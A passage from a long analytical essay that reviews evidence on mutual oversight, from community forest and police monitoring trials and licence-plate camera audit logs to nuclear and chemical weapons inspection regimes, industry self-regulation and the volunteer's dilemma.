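Ostrom studied communities that had chosen to monitor their own forests and canals. In *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts* (2021), Slough, Rubenson and colleagues asked whether outsiders could start such monitoring in communities that had not chosen it. They coordinated trials in 747 communities in six countries. Villagers monitored forests in Liberia, Peru and Uganda and groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica. In China, urban residents monitored rivers and other surface water for pollution.

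Purohit describes the trials' common design in a brief of the same title for EGAP, the research network behind them. Organisers trained local monitors and paid them to report every month or quarter for at least a year. They passed the findings to residents and, in most countries, also to a body that managed the resource. The researchers measured physical outcomes, such as forest loss, the electricity used by wells and pollutant concentrations.

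In five of the six countries, at least 80% of the communities monitored in every quarter. Overall, people used less of the resource, knew more about it and were more satisfied with its condition. Purohit describes the gains as modest and says they were largest where overuse had been worst. Attitudes to conservation did not change consistently, as people became more protective of the forest in Liberia and less so in Peru.

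Brazil was the exception on uptake, since few of the 80 communities that were supposed to monitor their groundwater kept it up. The organisers had a weaker presence there, and the water-level sensors did not work everywhere. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were less likely to take part when their leaders or residents struggled to coordinate, or when there were physical obstacles. Groundwater is out of sight, so neighbours cannot easily see how much others pump.

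Payment may explain why monitoring held up elsewhere. A villager who counts stumps in a forest does work that benefits everybody, and the Javanese road experiment suggests that few people will do such work for long without pay. A wage gives monitors a personal reason to do it. However, the trials did not compare paid monitors with unpaid ones, and they ended after 12 to 15 months, so they do not show whether monitoring would have continued after the payments stopped.

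Community policing relies on residents to report what they see and on the police to respond. *Community policing does not build citizen trust in police or reduce crime* (Blair, Weinstein and colleagues, 2021) tested it in Brazil, Colombia, Liberia, Pakistan, the Philippines and Uganda, in areas with about 9 million residents. The local police held town meetings, planned more foot patrols, and set up ways to report crimes. In some places residents could also use a hotline to report abuse by officers. The idea was that police who acted on reports would earn trust, which would bring more reports.

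Afterwards the researchers surveyed 18,382 citizens and 874 officers. Crime had not fallen and cooperation with the police had not increased in any of the six countries. Neither police abuse nor reports of it had changed. Blair and colleagues could rule out even minor improvements or harm in their main measures.

Weak execution is part of the reason. Foot patrols did not increase much anywhere. But residents of Monrovia, Liberia, noticed far more meetings and patrols than people in comparison areas did, and crime did not fall there either. The researchers found little evidence in any country that police acted on what residents told them. Police leaders who had promised support moved to other posts or lost interest, and their officers lacked the means to follow up complaints. In Pakistan, police needed a magistrate's approval to investigate many crimes.

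Earlier experiments give some support to the idea that results depend on the response. Blair and colleagues reviewed 43 of them, about three quarters from the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. Programmes in which the police worked on specific problems that residents had raised probably reduced crime.

### What the watchers had to gain, and what they could do

The trials differ in so many ways that no single cause can account for their results, but three differences correlate fairly well with whether monitoring worked.

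| What citizens watched | Who gained from watching | Who could act on a report | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wages on Java | The worker who was owed them | The village meeting, which could demand repayment | Large fall in missing wages |
| Road materials on Java | The whole village, a little each | The same meeting | No change |
| Ugandan clinics from 2014 | Patients in general | Health officials, who did not always attend | Slightly better care, but no extra pressure from citizens |
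| Forests and water in six countries | All the users, and the paid monitors | The community or a management body | Modest fall in use |
| Crime in six countries | Residents in general | Police, who seldom followed up | No change |

The two Javanese rows are the strongest evidence, because the same people in the same meetings had the same power over both kinds of theft, and the difference was whether a watcher gained personally. The evidence about sanctions and official response is weaker. None of these researchers randomly chose which communities could punish, so they had to infer the importance of that power from failures and non-randomized comparisons.

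A personal stake is not enough to make citizen monitoring work. Ugandan patients had every reason to want their drugs, and residents of Monrovia to want less crime, but nothing happened after they watched or complained. People who learn that their complaints change nothing may stop making them, which would further weaken an already weak system of mutual oversight. A central regime that ignores its inspectors' reports fails in the same way, but its inspectors are still paid to keep reporting.

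Mutual oversight may also need more time than these experiments allowed. The communities in Ostrom's case studies had worked out their rules over generations, whereas the trials usually measured results within two years. Blair and colleagues limit their conclusion to what community policing achieves immediately and on its own.

### Watching the police watch the roads

In all of these trials, citizens monitored ordinary services. The licence-plate cameras of Flock Safety, an American company, are closer to the technologies that worry Bostrom, since they give police departments a powerful way to track people. The cameras photograph passing cars, and software reads the plates and alerts officers when one is on a list. Departments across the United States use the network.

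Misuse of such a system is hard to see from outside because drivers do not know when somebody has searched for their cars. An audit log could make it visible, since a supervisor, reporter or resident could review it later and ask about anything odd. State public-records laws let residents request many police records, so in principle people outside the police could obtain the log.

Search records have already revealed some unexpected uses of licence-plate cameras. Schneier (2026), in the security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, reports that the news site 404 Media reviewed data showing that police had used Flock's cameras at least hundreds of times to look for people instead of cars. They had typed descriptions such as "person on skateboard" and "heavy-set male with a black and white hat". Some searches mentioned a person's race or signs of their politics.

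A search for a man in a hat may be proper if he has just robbed a shop, so the search terms alone do not prove abuse, but they help an outsider decide which searches to ask about. A plate number is much less useful, because the car of a wanted thief and the car of an officer's former wife look the same in a list. The outsider must then rely on the reason the officer typed, and an officer who is misusing the system will type a legitimate one. An outsider could still notice that one officer had searched for the same plate every night for a month.

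For the same reason, small changes in what a department releases can make a log nearly useless. If it blacks out the search terms, nobody can find the skateboarder. If it replaces typed reasons with a short menu, every entry may read "investigation". If it removes the officers' names, nobody can spot the officer who keeps looking up the same car. Some of these changes protect people, since publishing plate numbers and descriptions would expose drivers and pedestrians. A department could give the complete log to an independent inspector and a trimmed one to the public, although residents would then have to trust the inspector.

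An audit log also would not have revealed the best-known recent mistake. According to Schneier, police in Minnesota stopped and arrested a writer who was driving a Range Rover from the manufacturer's press fleet. The plate 34 03 DTM had been reported stolen from a dealer in Los Angeles, but the police report left out the two small middle digits, so the system searched for 34 DTM. The writer's plate was 34 10 DTM. Police in Minnesota were tracking four other cars with similar plates that week.

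Every step would have looked correct in a log. An officer entered a stolen plate, the cameras found those characters, and the local police responded to the alert. The company's spokesman said the software had worked as intended, because police want alerts even when only part of a plate matches, and that officers are supposed to check the rest. Somebody had to compare the list with the car itself to discover the error. This is the oracle problem again, because a log can accurately record a false report.

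The writer who exposed the mistake had a strong reason to pursue it, like the Javanese labourer with missing wages, and also had an audience, which most arrested drivers do not. After the bad publicity, Flock explained itself in detail. Its chief executive also apologised for calling privacy advocates terrorists, a word he had used the year before about a group that practises sousveillance by mapping the company's cameras.

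These are mild sanctions. The company blamed the police for failing to check the plate, and the Los Angeles police had to correct their report and update Flock's system before the wrong entry could disappear. This is the clinic problem on a larger scale, because a driver in Minnesota who is harmed by the error has no vote in Los Angeles, where the officials who can correct it work.

Central control would not have prevented the error, since the wrong entry came from a police department and reached other departments through a shared list. One office would have been responsible, so it might have corrected the error faster. But that office would have had less reason to admit that the plate-matching method was at fault if the driver had not been free to publish the story.

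### From roads to dangerous technologies

The road experiment is the best evidence in this field, and it is discouraging about both kinds of control. Even when an audit was certain, villages lost about 70% as much as they would have without one. If a police force reduced the 8,000 hypothetical attackers in Bostrom's example by the same proportion, more than 5,500 would remain. The comparison is imperfect because the Panopticon would step in before the act, and because the auditors had no real threat of prosecution behind them. Still, the experiment is evidence against assuming that inspecting everything prevents everything.

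The trials are a poor guide to whether citizens could catch people who misuse technologies such as DNA synthesis, and where they apply, they are mostly evidence against relying on the general public. A labourer knows how many days they worked, and a villager can see that a hillside has lost its trees, but few residents could recognise a dangerous DNA sequence. The benefit of stopping an epidemic is also shared among more people than the benefit of a good road, so the temptation to leave the monitoring to others is probably greater.

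None of these experiments tested monitoring by rival laboratories, suppliers or others who understand the work, so the poor results in clinics and police stations are not evidence against reciprocal accountability between experts. The forest trials are mildly encouraging because they show that outsiders can set up and pay for monitoring where none existed.

The evidence applies best to monitoring the people who do the monitoring. An official who steals road money and an officer who misuses a camera network are both abusing a position of trust, usually for small gains, and both could lose their careers. Ordinary deterrence can work on them, as it did on the village heads who faced re-election. Their victims also have the personal stake that made Javanese labourers such good monitors. But a labourer knows when wages have not arrived, while the man in the black and white hat may never learn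 that anyone searched for him unless someone shows him the log.

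## Have rival states and firms managed to inspect one another?

Rival governments and competing firms employ experts who can spot what ordinary residents would miss, and they have a strong reason to look because each loses if another cheats. They have tried inspecting one another for decades, and while some of these arrangements have become routine, others go entirely unused. Before these attempts, the United States proposed a plan that would have left rivals very little to inspect.

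### One owner for atomic energy

In January 1946 a US government committee asked five consultants how the world could control atomic energy. One of them was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. They first looked for a workable system of inspection, but concluded unanimously in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) that inspection alone offered "no prospect of security".

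Building a power station and building a bomb require mostly the same steps, so a country could make bomb material for years without breaking a promise not to build bombs. Inspectors would have to understand the work as well as the people doing it, because they could not search for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. The consultants cited an estimate of 300 inspectors for a single diffusion plant, which enriches uranium by forcing it as a gas through porous barriers. Those inspectors would have to question staff of every rank in a country that resented them, and the consultants doubted that able people would want such dreary work. Each country, suspecting that others were cheating, would also have a reason to start secret work of its own.

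*The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* proposed changing what inspectors would have to look for. An international authority would own or lease every useful deposit of uranium and thorium and run every plant that could make bomb material. It would also do its own research so that no government could surprise it with a new method. Countries and companies could still do safer work, such as making radioactive tracers. An inspector who found anyone else's enrichment plant would not have to work out what the owners intended, because having the plant would itself be an offence.

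This was a central regime, but it tracked materials and plants and left most people alone. It depended on a lucky fact: uranium is the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction. The consultants wrote that the problem would be vastly harder if atomic energy came from clay or iron, a case close to Bostrom's example of easy nukes.

Bernard Baruch, the American delegate, presented a tougher version to the United Nations on 14 June 1946. In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he demanded quick punishment that no country could veto. The UN Charter allowed any of five great powers to block a penalty. Baruch warned that a government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the controls and punishments were working effectively.

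The Soviet Union offered its own plan five days later. It wanted countries to ban atomic weapons first, and its foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, denounced Baruch's plan as a way of preserving the American monopoly. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes papers from Stalin's files in which a scientific adviser warned Molotov in October that the Soviet position looked weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. Molotov then proposed permanent international inspection, but within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

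Ten members of the UN's Atomic Energy Commission voted for Baruch's proposals at the end of 1946, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan still faced a Soviet veto in the Security Council, and it was a dead letter by early 1947, according to the US Department of Energy's *International Control*.

Better drafting would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up the bomb and knew that President Truman would not give up his either. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined", meaning there were more causes than were needed to produce it. By their account, the US administration had also lost whatever hope it had by mid-1946.

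The hardest part of such a regime is starting it. The committee chaired by Dean Acheson estimated that the information needed even to discuss the plan might shorten a capable rival's five-year effort to build a bomb by a year. The rivals would also have had to trust a country that kept its bombs until the last stage. Nobody built the authority, so the episode is evidence about whether rivals will agree to a central regime but tells us little about how well one would work.

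### Argentina and Brazil check each other

Argentina and Brazil relied on inspection while each kept its nuclear plants under national control, an arrangement the consultants of 1946 had thought hopeless. The two neighbours had long been rivals, and for years both did nuclear work that outsiders could not fully inspect. In July 1991 they agreed to use nuclear energy only for peaceful purposes and set up a joint agency, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC), to verify compliance.

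The agency has a small permanent staff and borrows about 50 inspectors from each country. Each country's inspectors inspect the other's plants. *Three Decades of ABACC* (Gonzalez, de Araujo and colleagues, 2024) describes how the system works. Operators in both countries keep accounts of their nuclear material under the same rules. Inspectors verify those accounts by counting and weighing items, measuring radiation, sending samples to laboratories, checking that nobody has broken the seals on containers, and reviewing film from the agency's cameras. They visit more often where the material is closer to being usable in a bomb.

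If the figures do not match, the agency's technical staff follow up at once. An unresolved mismatch may become an "anomaly", which goes to a commission that tells the country concerned. A country that has broken the agreement must correct the breach.

In 2023 ABACC made about 167 inspections and visits to 76 facilities, which took 874 inspector-days including travel and paperwork. The 1946 estimate called for 300 inspectors at one plant, each working 220 days a year, or 66,000 inspector-days. Technology explains part of the difference. ABACC's 39 cameras and hundreds of seals help monitor facilities between visits, and inspectors can now wipe a surface with a cloth and tell from the particles how far uranium has been enriched. The plants differ too, since Brazil enriches uranium on a small scale with centrifuges. The 1946 figure also assumed a country determined to cheat.

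In a two-country system, both countries might agree to overlook violations. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, guards against this. Under a four-way agreement in force since 1994, ABACC sends the IAEA its inspection reports, and the IAEA verifies the findings with its own measurements. The two agencies often inspect together, and ABACC's *Our Work* mentions software that ABACC developed for joint audits of plant records. The agreement requires them to reach independent conclusions and to avoid unnecessary duplication. These aims conflict, because the IAEA has to trust the two countries' own inspectors on every check it leaves to ABACC.

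ABACC has little power to impose penalties itself. A government that refused to correct an anomaly would alarm its neighbour and then face the IAEA, which can refer a country to the Security Council. Argentina and Brazil also kept the right to use nuclear reactors to power submarines. Brazil is developing such a submarine, and inspectors cannot easily check fuel inside a vessel at sea.

An ABACC official told Inter Press Service that the inspections generate a lot of trust, but also that the system works well because Argentina and Brazil are on very good terms and have no conflicts. The order of events supports the point about good relations. The two countries' presidents met at Puerto Iguazú in 1985, and the countries spent years building confidence before they created the agency. The United States had to decide in 1946 whether to give up its bombs, but Argentina and Brazil had none to give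 up.

Gonzalez and colleagues, who work for ABACC, the agency through which Argentina and Brazil inspect each other's nuclear facilities, call it a success. Neither country has built a bomb in more than thirty years, though both may simply have lost interest in having one. Even then, the inspections would have been useful because they let each government see that the other had lost interest.

### Americans and Russians count missiles

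The United States and the Soviet Union were a harder case because they had thousands of nuclear warheads aimed at each other. In 1987 they signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres. By 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 missiles under each other's inspection. Each country could also station up to 30 inspectors outside one of the other's missile factories, at Votkinsk in Russia and Magna in Utah, to check what came out.

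These inspections ended in 2001 because the negotiators had assumed thirteen years would be enough to confirm that the missiles were gone. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it and made accusations of its own. Neither side still had the right to inspect the other, so the dispute rested on intelligence that each could dismiss. The United States left the treaty in 2019.

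Larger missiles came under separate treaties. In 2010, Presidents Obama and Medvedev signed New START, which Good Authority's *Good to Know* describes as the successor to a 1991 treaty. It limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and 700 deployed missiles and bombers. According to NTI, the treaty's checks included short-notice inspections of nuclear bases. Each country could make 18 visits a year, and they exchanged data on their forces twice a year.

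On up to ten of those visits, inspectors went to a base with armed missiles. The hosts told them how many warheads each missile carried, and the inspectors chose one missile to check. The hosts then opened that missile and showed them the warheads under cloth covers, so that they could count them without learning the design. Like Garfinkel's bomb-sniffing dog, the covers allowed a check while limiting what else it revealed.

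Checking ten missiles a year was a meaningful test because the hosts did not know which ones the inspectors would choose. If a country had put extra warheads on a tenth of its missiles and the inspectors chose at random, they would have about a 65% chance of finding at least one overloaded missile in the first year and an 88% chance within two years. A country that cheated with only one missile in a hundred would probably go undetected for years, though it would gain very little.

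The two countries stopped the visits in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never restarted them. CBS News' *Last arms control treaty limiting U.S., Russian nuclear weapons expires* reports that Russia suspended inspections and stopped sending notifications during its war in Ukraine. American officials still believed that Russia had not gone far over the limits. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* quotes a judgement that Russia "may have exceeded" the warhead limit by a small number during parts of 2024. Satellite images can show missile silos and submarines, but not how many warheads are inside, so only inspectors could have provided a count.

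When New START expired on 5 February 2026, the United States and Russia were left, for the first time in decades, with no binding limits on their arsenals and no right to inspect each other's. The previous September, Russia had offered to respect the treaty's main limits for another year, without verification. President Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea, but did not take up the offer. According to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026), the administration wants talks that include China. CFR's *Nukes Without Limits* mentions reports that Washington and Moscow had agreed to keep talking, but according to the Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026), there were no active negotiations that month.

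Inspections between rivals can survive a good deal of hostility, but either side can end them, and tends to do so when relations are at their worst and the inspections would be most useful. A stronger central regime would be harder to leave, but existing central bodies have the same weakness. North Korea expelled the IAEA's inspectors in 2002 and soon afterwards announced its withdrawal from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which required it to accept inspections.

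### A power that nobody has used

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, gives its members a much stronger right. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) routinely visit sites that governments have declared, and by July 2023 they had confirmed the destruction of every declared stockpile. Any member can also demand that the OPCW carry out a "challenge inspection" of any place in another member's territory, declared or not, and the accused government has no right to refuse. The OPCW's executive council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote to do so within 12 hours.

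No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention. Greengarden (2020), in *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention*, called the procedure "uncharted territory" more than twenty years after the convention took effect. Greengarden's example was Douma, a Syrian town then held by rebels, where a gas cylinder dropped from a government helicopter onto a residential building killed about 43 people in April 2018. That attack seems as strong a case for a challenge inspection as any.

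But the accuser takes most of the risk. It may have to reveal how it got its information, and the accused may demand an inspection in return. The accused can also keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they reach the country. If a government is 80% sure of its accusation, and a guilty state has an even chance of clearing away the evidence in time, the inspectors have only a 40% chance of finding anything. An inspection that found nothing would help to clear a guilty government. Every member would benefit from a successful challenge, so each can hope that another will make it.

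Discoveries in Syria have since given a rough measure of what ordinary procedures missed. Syria joined the convention in 2013 and declared a stockpile, which other countries then removed and destroyed. After rebels overthrew Bashar al-Assad's government in December 2024, the new authorities began to cooperate. The OPCW (2026) reports that its team visited undeclared items at a military base that January and saw 14 large storage containers. In May, according to AFP's *Undeclared chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026), a search of several priority locations found dozens of undeclared munitions, including aerial bombs and rockets.

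The inspectors found these weapons because a new government helped them look. Nobody can say whether a challenge inspection would have found them earlier, since Assad's officials might have emptied the sites or obstructed the team. But an attempt might have forced the officials to choose between opening a base and openly breaking the convention.

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no inspectors. Its members promise not to develop or keep biological weapons, and a government that suspects another can complain to the Security Council, where each permanent member, then including the Soviet Union, has a veto. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme. Governments spent years negotiating an inspection system, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Its officials argued that inspectors would miss weapons work while exposing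 the secrets of American laboratories and drug companies.

That objection was partly self-interested, but the difficulty is real, since a fermenter that grows a vaccine could also grow a weapon. The consultants of 1946 raised the same problem with nuclear plants and proposed putting them under a single owner, but nobody could plausibly own every fermenter in the world.

### Citizens who report their own state

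The physicist Joseph Rotblat (1993) argues in *Societal Verification* that technical methods of inspection are good enough for treaties that reduce nuclear arsenals, but not for a treaty that abolishes them. If everybody else had disarmed, a state that hid a few bombs could blackmail the world. Rotblat writes that governments generally accept verification that is 90 to 95% effective for other weapons, but a ban on nuclear weapons would need verification that is very nearly 100% effective.

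To close it, Rotblat wanted every country that signed such a treaty to give its citizens the legal right and duty to report breaches, including their own government's, to an international authority. A citizen who told foreigners about a secret weapons plant would then be obeying the law instead of committing treason. The idea was already more than thirty years old. Two American lawyers, Grenville Clark and Louis Sohn, had suggested rewards for informants and asylum for them and their families. The physicist Leo Szilard proposed a tax-free reward of a million dollars, which the accused government would pay and get back if the information proved false.

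Rotblat expected the method to suit nuclear weapons especially well, because making them takes many specialists. If each insider independently had a 1% chance of reporting a project, the chance that at least one would report it would be about 99% for a project of 500 people, 39% for 50 people, and 5% for five people in a small biological laboratory. Rotblat also wanted organisations of scientists to keep a register of specialists and notice when one changed jobs or stopped publishing, or when an institute hired more young engineers than its stated work required.

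In 1958 pollsters asked people in six countries whether citizens should have a duty to report secret attempts to make nuclear weapons, and large majorities said yes. At least half in each country said they would report such an attempt themselves. Scientists and engineers were the most willing, at 84% compared with 69% of everyone else, although they made up only about 1.5% of the sample. Respondents risked nothing by answering, however, whereas Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, spent 18 years in prison for exposing Israel's nuclear weapons programme to a British newspaper in 1986.

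All six countries in the poll were democracies, and Rotblat takes up the harder case of Iraq under Saddam Hussein. A dictator who refused to join the treaty would reveal his intentions and face sanctions. If he joined, he would have to allow international monitoring offices in the country, where citizens could report. This assumes that people would dare to use them. A cheating government might also send hoaxes in bulk to discredit the system, so Rotblat would ignore anonymous reports and investigate the person behind each named one. That rule fits badly with the monitoring offices, because the people in most danger have the greatest need to stay anonymous.

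The arithmetic of reporting also fails under a dictator, because insiders no longer act independently. The government picks loyal people for the project, and the same fear keeps them all quiet. If inspectors caught 95% of breaches, citizens would have to report 98% of the rest to bring the total to 99.9%, and those would be disproportionately in countries where reporting was most dangerous.

Since Rotblat wrote, societal verification has moved away from relying on insiders with a duty to speak. NTI's *Redefining Societal Verification* focuses on social media, large datasets and commercial satellite images, which outside experts can study safely from another country. Bansak (2012) describes a proposal for mobile phone sensors that would help detect breaches, but finds it hard to be completely optimistic about either new or old methods. Al-Sayed (2022), in *Revisiting Societal Verification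 for Nuclear Non-proliferation and Arms Control*, re-examines the common impression that more transparency almost surely means more security.

Outsiders with satellite pictures can find a large construction site, but they can't see what a scientist in a basement can. Like the citizens in Rotblat's proposal, they also need somebody to act on what they find. In both cases, the public finds the evidence, and an international authority judges it and punishes violators.

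### Nuclear operators as hostages

On 28 March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. A presidential commission investigated both the company that ran it and its federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). That December American nuclear plant operators, fearing for the whole industry, founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another.

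INPO sends a team that includes experienced staff from other companies to each plant roughly every two years. The team watches people work, compares what it sees with the best practice elsewhere, and grades the plant. The plant's chief executive gets the results in person, and the heads of all the companies can find out how the others did at an annual meeting. A poor grade can also raise a plant's insurance premiums.

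The political scientist Joseph Rees drew on well over a hundred interviews for *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), his study of American nuclear safety after the Three Mile Island accident. He describes safety practices before the accident as appalling and the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a powerful force in the change that followed. The plant operators were hostages of each other because an accident at the worst plant would turn the public and the government against all of them, so even a well-run company had good reason to care how the others behaved. Most were local monopolies that competed little for customers, so they could share what they knew without losing business.

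The NRC also tightened its rules after the accident, and a history based on interviews cannot fully separate its effect from INPO's. The Peach Bottom plant, also in Pennsylvania, suggests how the two worked together. INPO had criticised its management for years without much result. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to close after finding that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then wrote a scathing assessment of the company's leadership, and the top executives soon left. The company could ignore peer pressure until the regulator showed that it could stop the plant earning money.

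### Chemical makers without a penalty

The chemical industry's self-regulation also followed a disaster. In 1984 gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. In response to public distrust, the American industry's trade association adopted a programme called Responsible Care in 1989 and required its members to follow the programme's codes of good practice. Jennifer Nash, in a chapter for the US National Academies, observes that trade associations take on this regulatory role only in industries that the public does not trust or considers inherently unsafe.

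King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), tested whether the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme worked. They used the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government to compare members of the Chemical Manufacturers Association, which ran the programme, with other chemical companies between 1987 and 1996. Companies that polluted more for their size and type of business were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members cleaned up more slowly than non-members.

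The comparison is evidence against the claim that the codes made members improve faster, but it does not prove that membership held anyone back, because firms chose whether to belong. Lenox told the Duke student newspaper two years later that the industry as a whole was getting cleaner, mainly because of public pressure and more efficient production. King and Lenox conclude that effective self-regulation is difficult to maintain without explicit sanctions. The programme had no outside inspectors and no real threat of expulsion, so a company could display the logo and leave the expensive part to others. This is tempting because, as Lenox (2004) points out in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, the whole industry often bears the harm from one firm's failure.

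Cunningham (1994), in *Policing Pollution*, had already found collective-action problems in Responsible Care. The programme did have some participatory monitoring, through a panel of outsiders who advised the industry association. A former member, writing on The Online Gadfly, recalls that the association abolished the panel in 2000 and dropped its replacement in 2006. The industry could therefore dismiss the people monitoring it.

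The industry responded to the criticism in 2002, when its spokesman told Duke's student newspaper that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that a new security programme would require third-party checks (Duke Chronicle, *Fuqua study finds pollution problems*, 2002). In the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King says that a federal report credited the research with helping the programme to improve. He adds that successful schemes usually rely on campaigners or the threat of government regulation to discipline members, and on outsiders to judge compliance.

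The nuclear and chemical industries differed in more than their rules. A few dozen companies ran American nuclear plants, and all of them joined INPO. The chemical industry had many more firms, most of them outside the association. A solvent leak also attracts far less attention than a reactor accident. The public could not easily tell a careful chemical company from a careless one, so a company that spent money on safety might get little credit for it.

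### What made rivals keep watching

Friendship between the parties explains ABACC well, but not why the United States and the Soviet Union let each other's inspectors into their missile bases. The arrangements differ more consistently in how an inspection begins and what the inspected party has to fear.

| Arrangement | What starts an inspection | What stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| ABACC | A routine based on the plant and its material | The IAEA, which makes its own measurements |
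| INF Treaty and New START | A quota of visits that either side can use | The other side's freedom to leave and rearm |
| Challenge inspections | One government's accusation of another | The convention's other members |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Nothing, as it has no inspectors | The Security Council, subject to vetoes |
| INPO | A visit to every plant about every two years | The NRC, which can close a plant |
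| Responsible Care in the 1990s | Nothing beyond the firm's own reports | No explicit sanction |

An Argentine inspector's routine visit to a Brazilian plant implies nothing about Brazil, whereas a challenge inspection amounts to a public charge of cheating. Routine inspections also solve much of the problem of who will do the work, because inspectors go whether or not any government feels strongly enough to send them. This suggests that negotiators who want searches of undeclared sites would do better to require a few in every member state each year, chosen partly by lot, than to wait for one government to accuse another. Nobody has tried this with chemical weapons, and governments with something to hide would presumably vote against it.

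The American and Russian inspections had no higher authority to enforce them, so the main way to punish cheating was to leave the treaty, which also ended the inspections. When the United States withdrew from the INF Treaty, Russia became free to build the missiles it was accused of hiding. A regulator like the NRC can punish a company and keep inspecting it. INPO, the clearest success among firms, therefore depended on something close to a central regime, as many of Ostrom's communities depended on courts and legislatures in the background.

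A regulator may also need firms to inspect one another. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant for breaking a rule, but people who run reactors are better placed to notice complacency in a control room, and they will speak more frankly to a colleague than to an official who might fine them. The industry's Institute of Nuclear Power Operations protects that frankness by keeping its reports and grades confidential. The companies and the regulator can still learn how a plant is doing, but people who live nearby cannot look up its grade.

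## Why do watchers fail to watch, report or punish?

A reactor operator who sees a colleague asleep on duty has to decide whether to report it. If the report prevents an accident, everyone who lives near the plant benefits. But the operator who reports it has to spend an evening on paperwork, will probably lose a friend and may lose their job. Others on the shift may have seen the same thing, so the operator is tempted to leave the report to them.

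Free-riding, where each watcher leaves the work to others, can defeat mutual oversight even when there are many watchers and all of them want the misuse to stop. It helps explain why no government has ever requested a challenge inspection for chemical weapons.

### The volunteer's dilemma

In *Volunteer's Dilemma*, Diekmann (1985) analysed a game in which one volunteer is enough to provide something everybody wants. Suppose *N* people see a laboratory misusing its DNA synthesiser. If at least one reports it, they all gain *b*, the value of being safe. Anyone who reports loses *c*, which is smaller than *b*. They all decide at the same time, without talking to one another.

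An observer would stay silent if they knew somebody else would report, but would report if they knew nobody else would. Game theorists usually look for an equilibrium in which everyone stays silent with the same probability, *s*, and nobody could do better by changing their behaviour alone.

Reporting is worth *b* − *c* for certain. Silence is worth *b* if at least one of the other *N* − 1 people reports, and nothing otherwise. The chance that none of them reports is *s*ᴺ⁻¹, so silence is worth *b*(1 − *s*ᴺ⁻¹) on average. The two choices are equally good when *s*ᴺ⁻¹ = *c*/*b*, which gives

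*s* = (*c*/*b*)^(1/(*N*−1)).

The chance that all *N* observers stay silent is *s*ᴺ, or (*c*/*b*)^(*N*/(*N*−1)). The following results assume that reporting costs a tenth of what each observer stands to gain.

| Observers | Chance that a given observer stays silent | Chance that nobody reports | Average number of reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10% | 1% | 1.8 |
| 5 | 56% | 5.6% | 2.2 |
| 10 | 77% | 7.7% | 2.3 |
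| 100 | 98% | 9.8% | 2.3 |

A hundred observers are about ten times as likely as two to let the misuse pass, because each added observer gives the others a little more reason to keep quiet. However many observers there are, the chance that all of them stay silent never rises above 10%, the ratio of cost to benefit.

*Let George Do It* connects the game to the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 claim that the larger a group is, the further it falls short of providing what its members want. One report protects a thousand people as well as it protects two, but in Diekmann's game free-riding cancels out the whole advantage this should give a large group. Everyone's average gain is *b* − *c*, the same as if they always reported.

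### Two formulas for one crowd

This is much more pessimistic than the formula for independent watchers, in which a hundred people with a 2% chance each of noticing a misuse gave an 87% chance that somebody would notice, and two hundred gave 98%. Those figures are also the chance of a report only if everyone who notices reports, however many others could do it instead. Diekmann's game, by contrast, assumes that everybody notices, and that they act only as often as it is in their interest.

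Real watchers fall somewhere between these two cases. Suppose each watcher has a 2% chance of noticing, the burden of reporting is still a tenth of the benefit, and a watcher who notices doesn't know who else has. Among a hundred watchers, there is a 13.5% chance that none of the other 99 has noticed. Because that is more than 10%, it is worth reporting, and the chance of a report is still 87%. Above about 115 watchers, those who notice do better by sometimes keeping quiet. With two hundred watchers, the chance of a report is then 90%, instead of the 98% it would be if everyone who noticed reported, and adding more watchers doesn't raise it.

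The ceiling is roughly 1 − *c*/*b*, where *c* is the cost of reporting and *b* is the benefit. To reach the 99.9% that Bostrom's worst cases require, the cost would have to be less than a thousandth of the benefit. That can be hard to achieve even when a deadly epidemic threatens the observer's own life, because observers seldom know what they are looking at. A technician who thinks there is one chance in 500 that a colleague's odd order is sinister has to divide the benefit by 500, and the cost of accusing an innocent colleague is at least as high as the cost of accusing a guilty one.

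A central regime largely avoids the problem by paying people to report, but the problem recurs inside the agency. Ten officers who know that their chief reads private files for personal reasons are in the same position as ten people outside a suspicious laboratory, and they have fewer places to complain.

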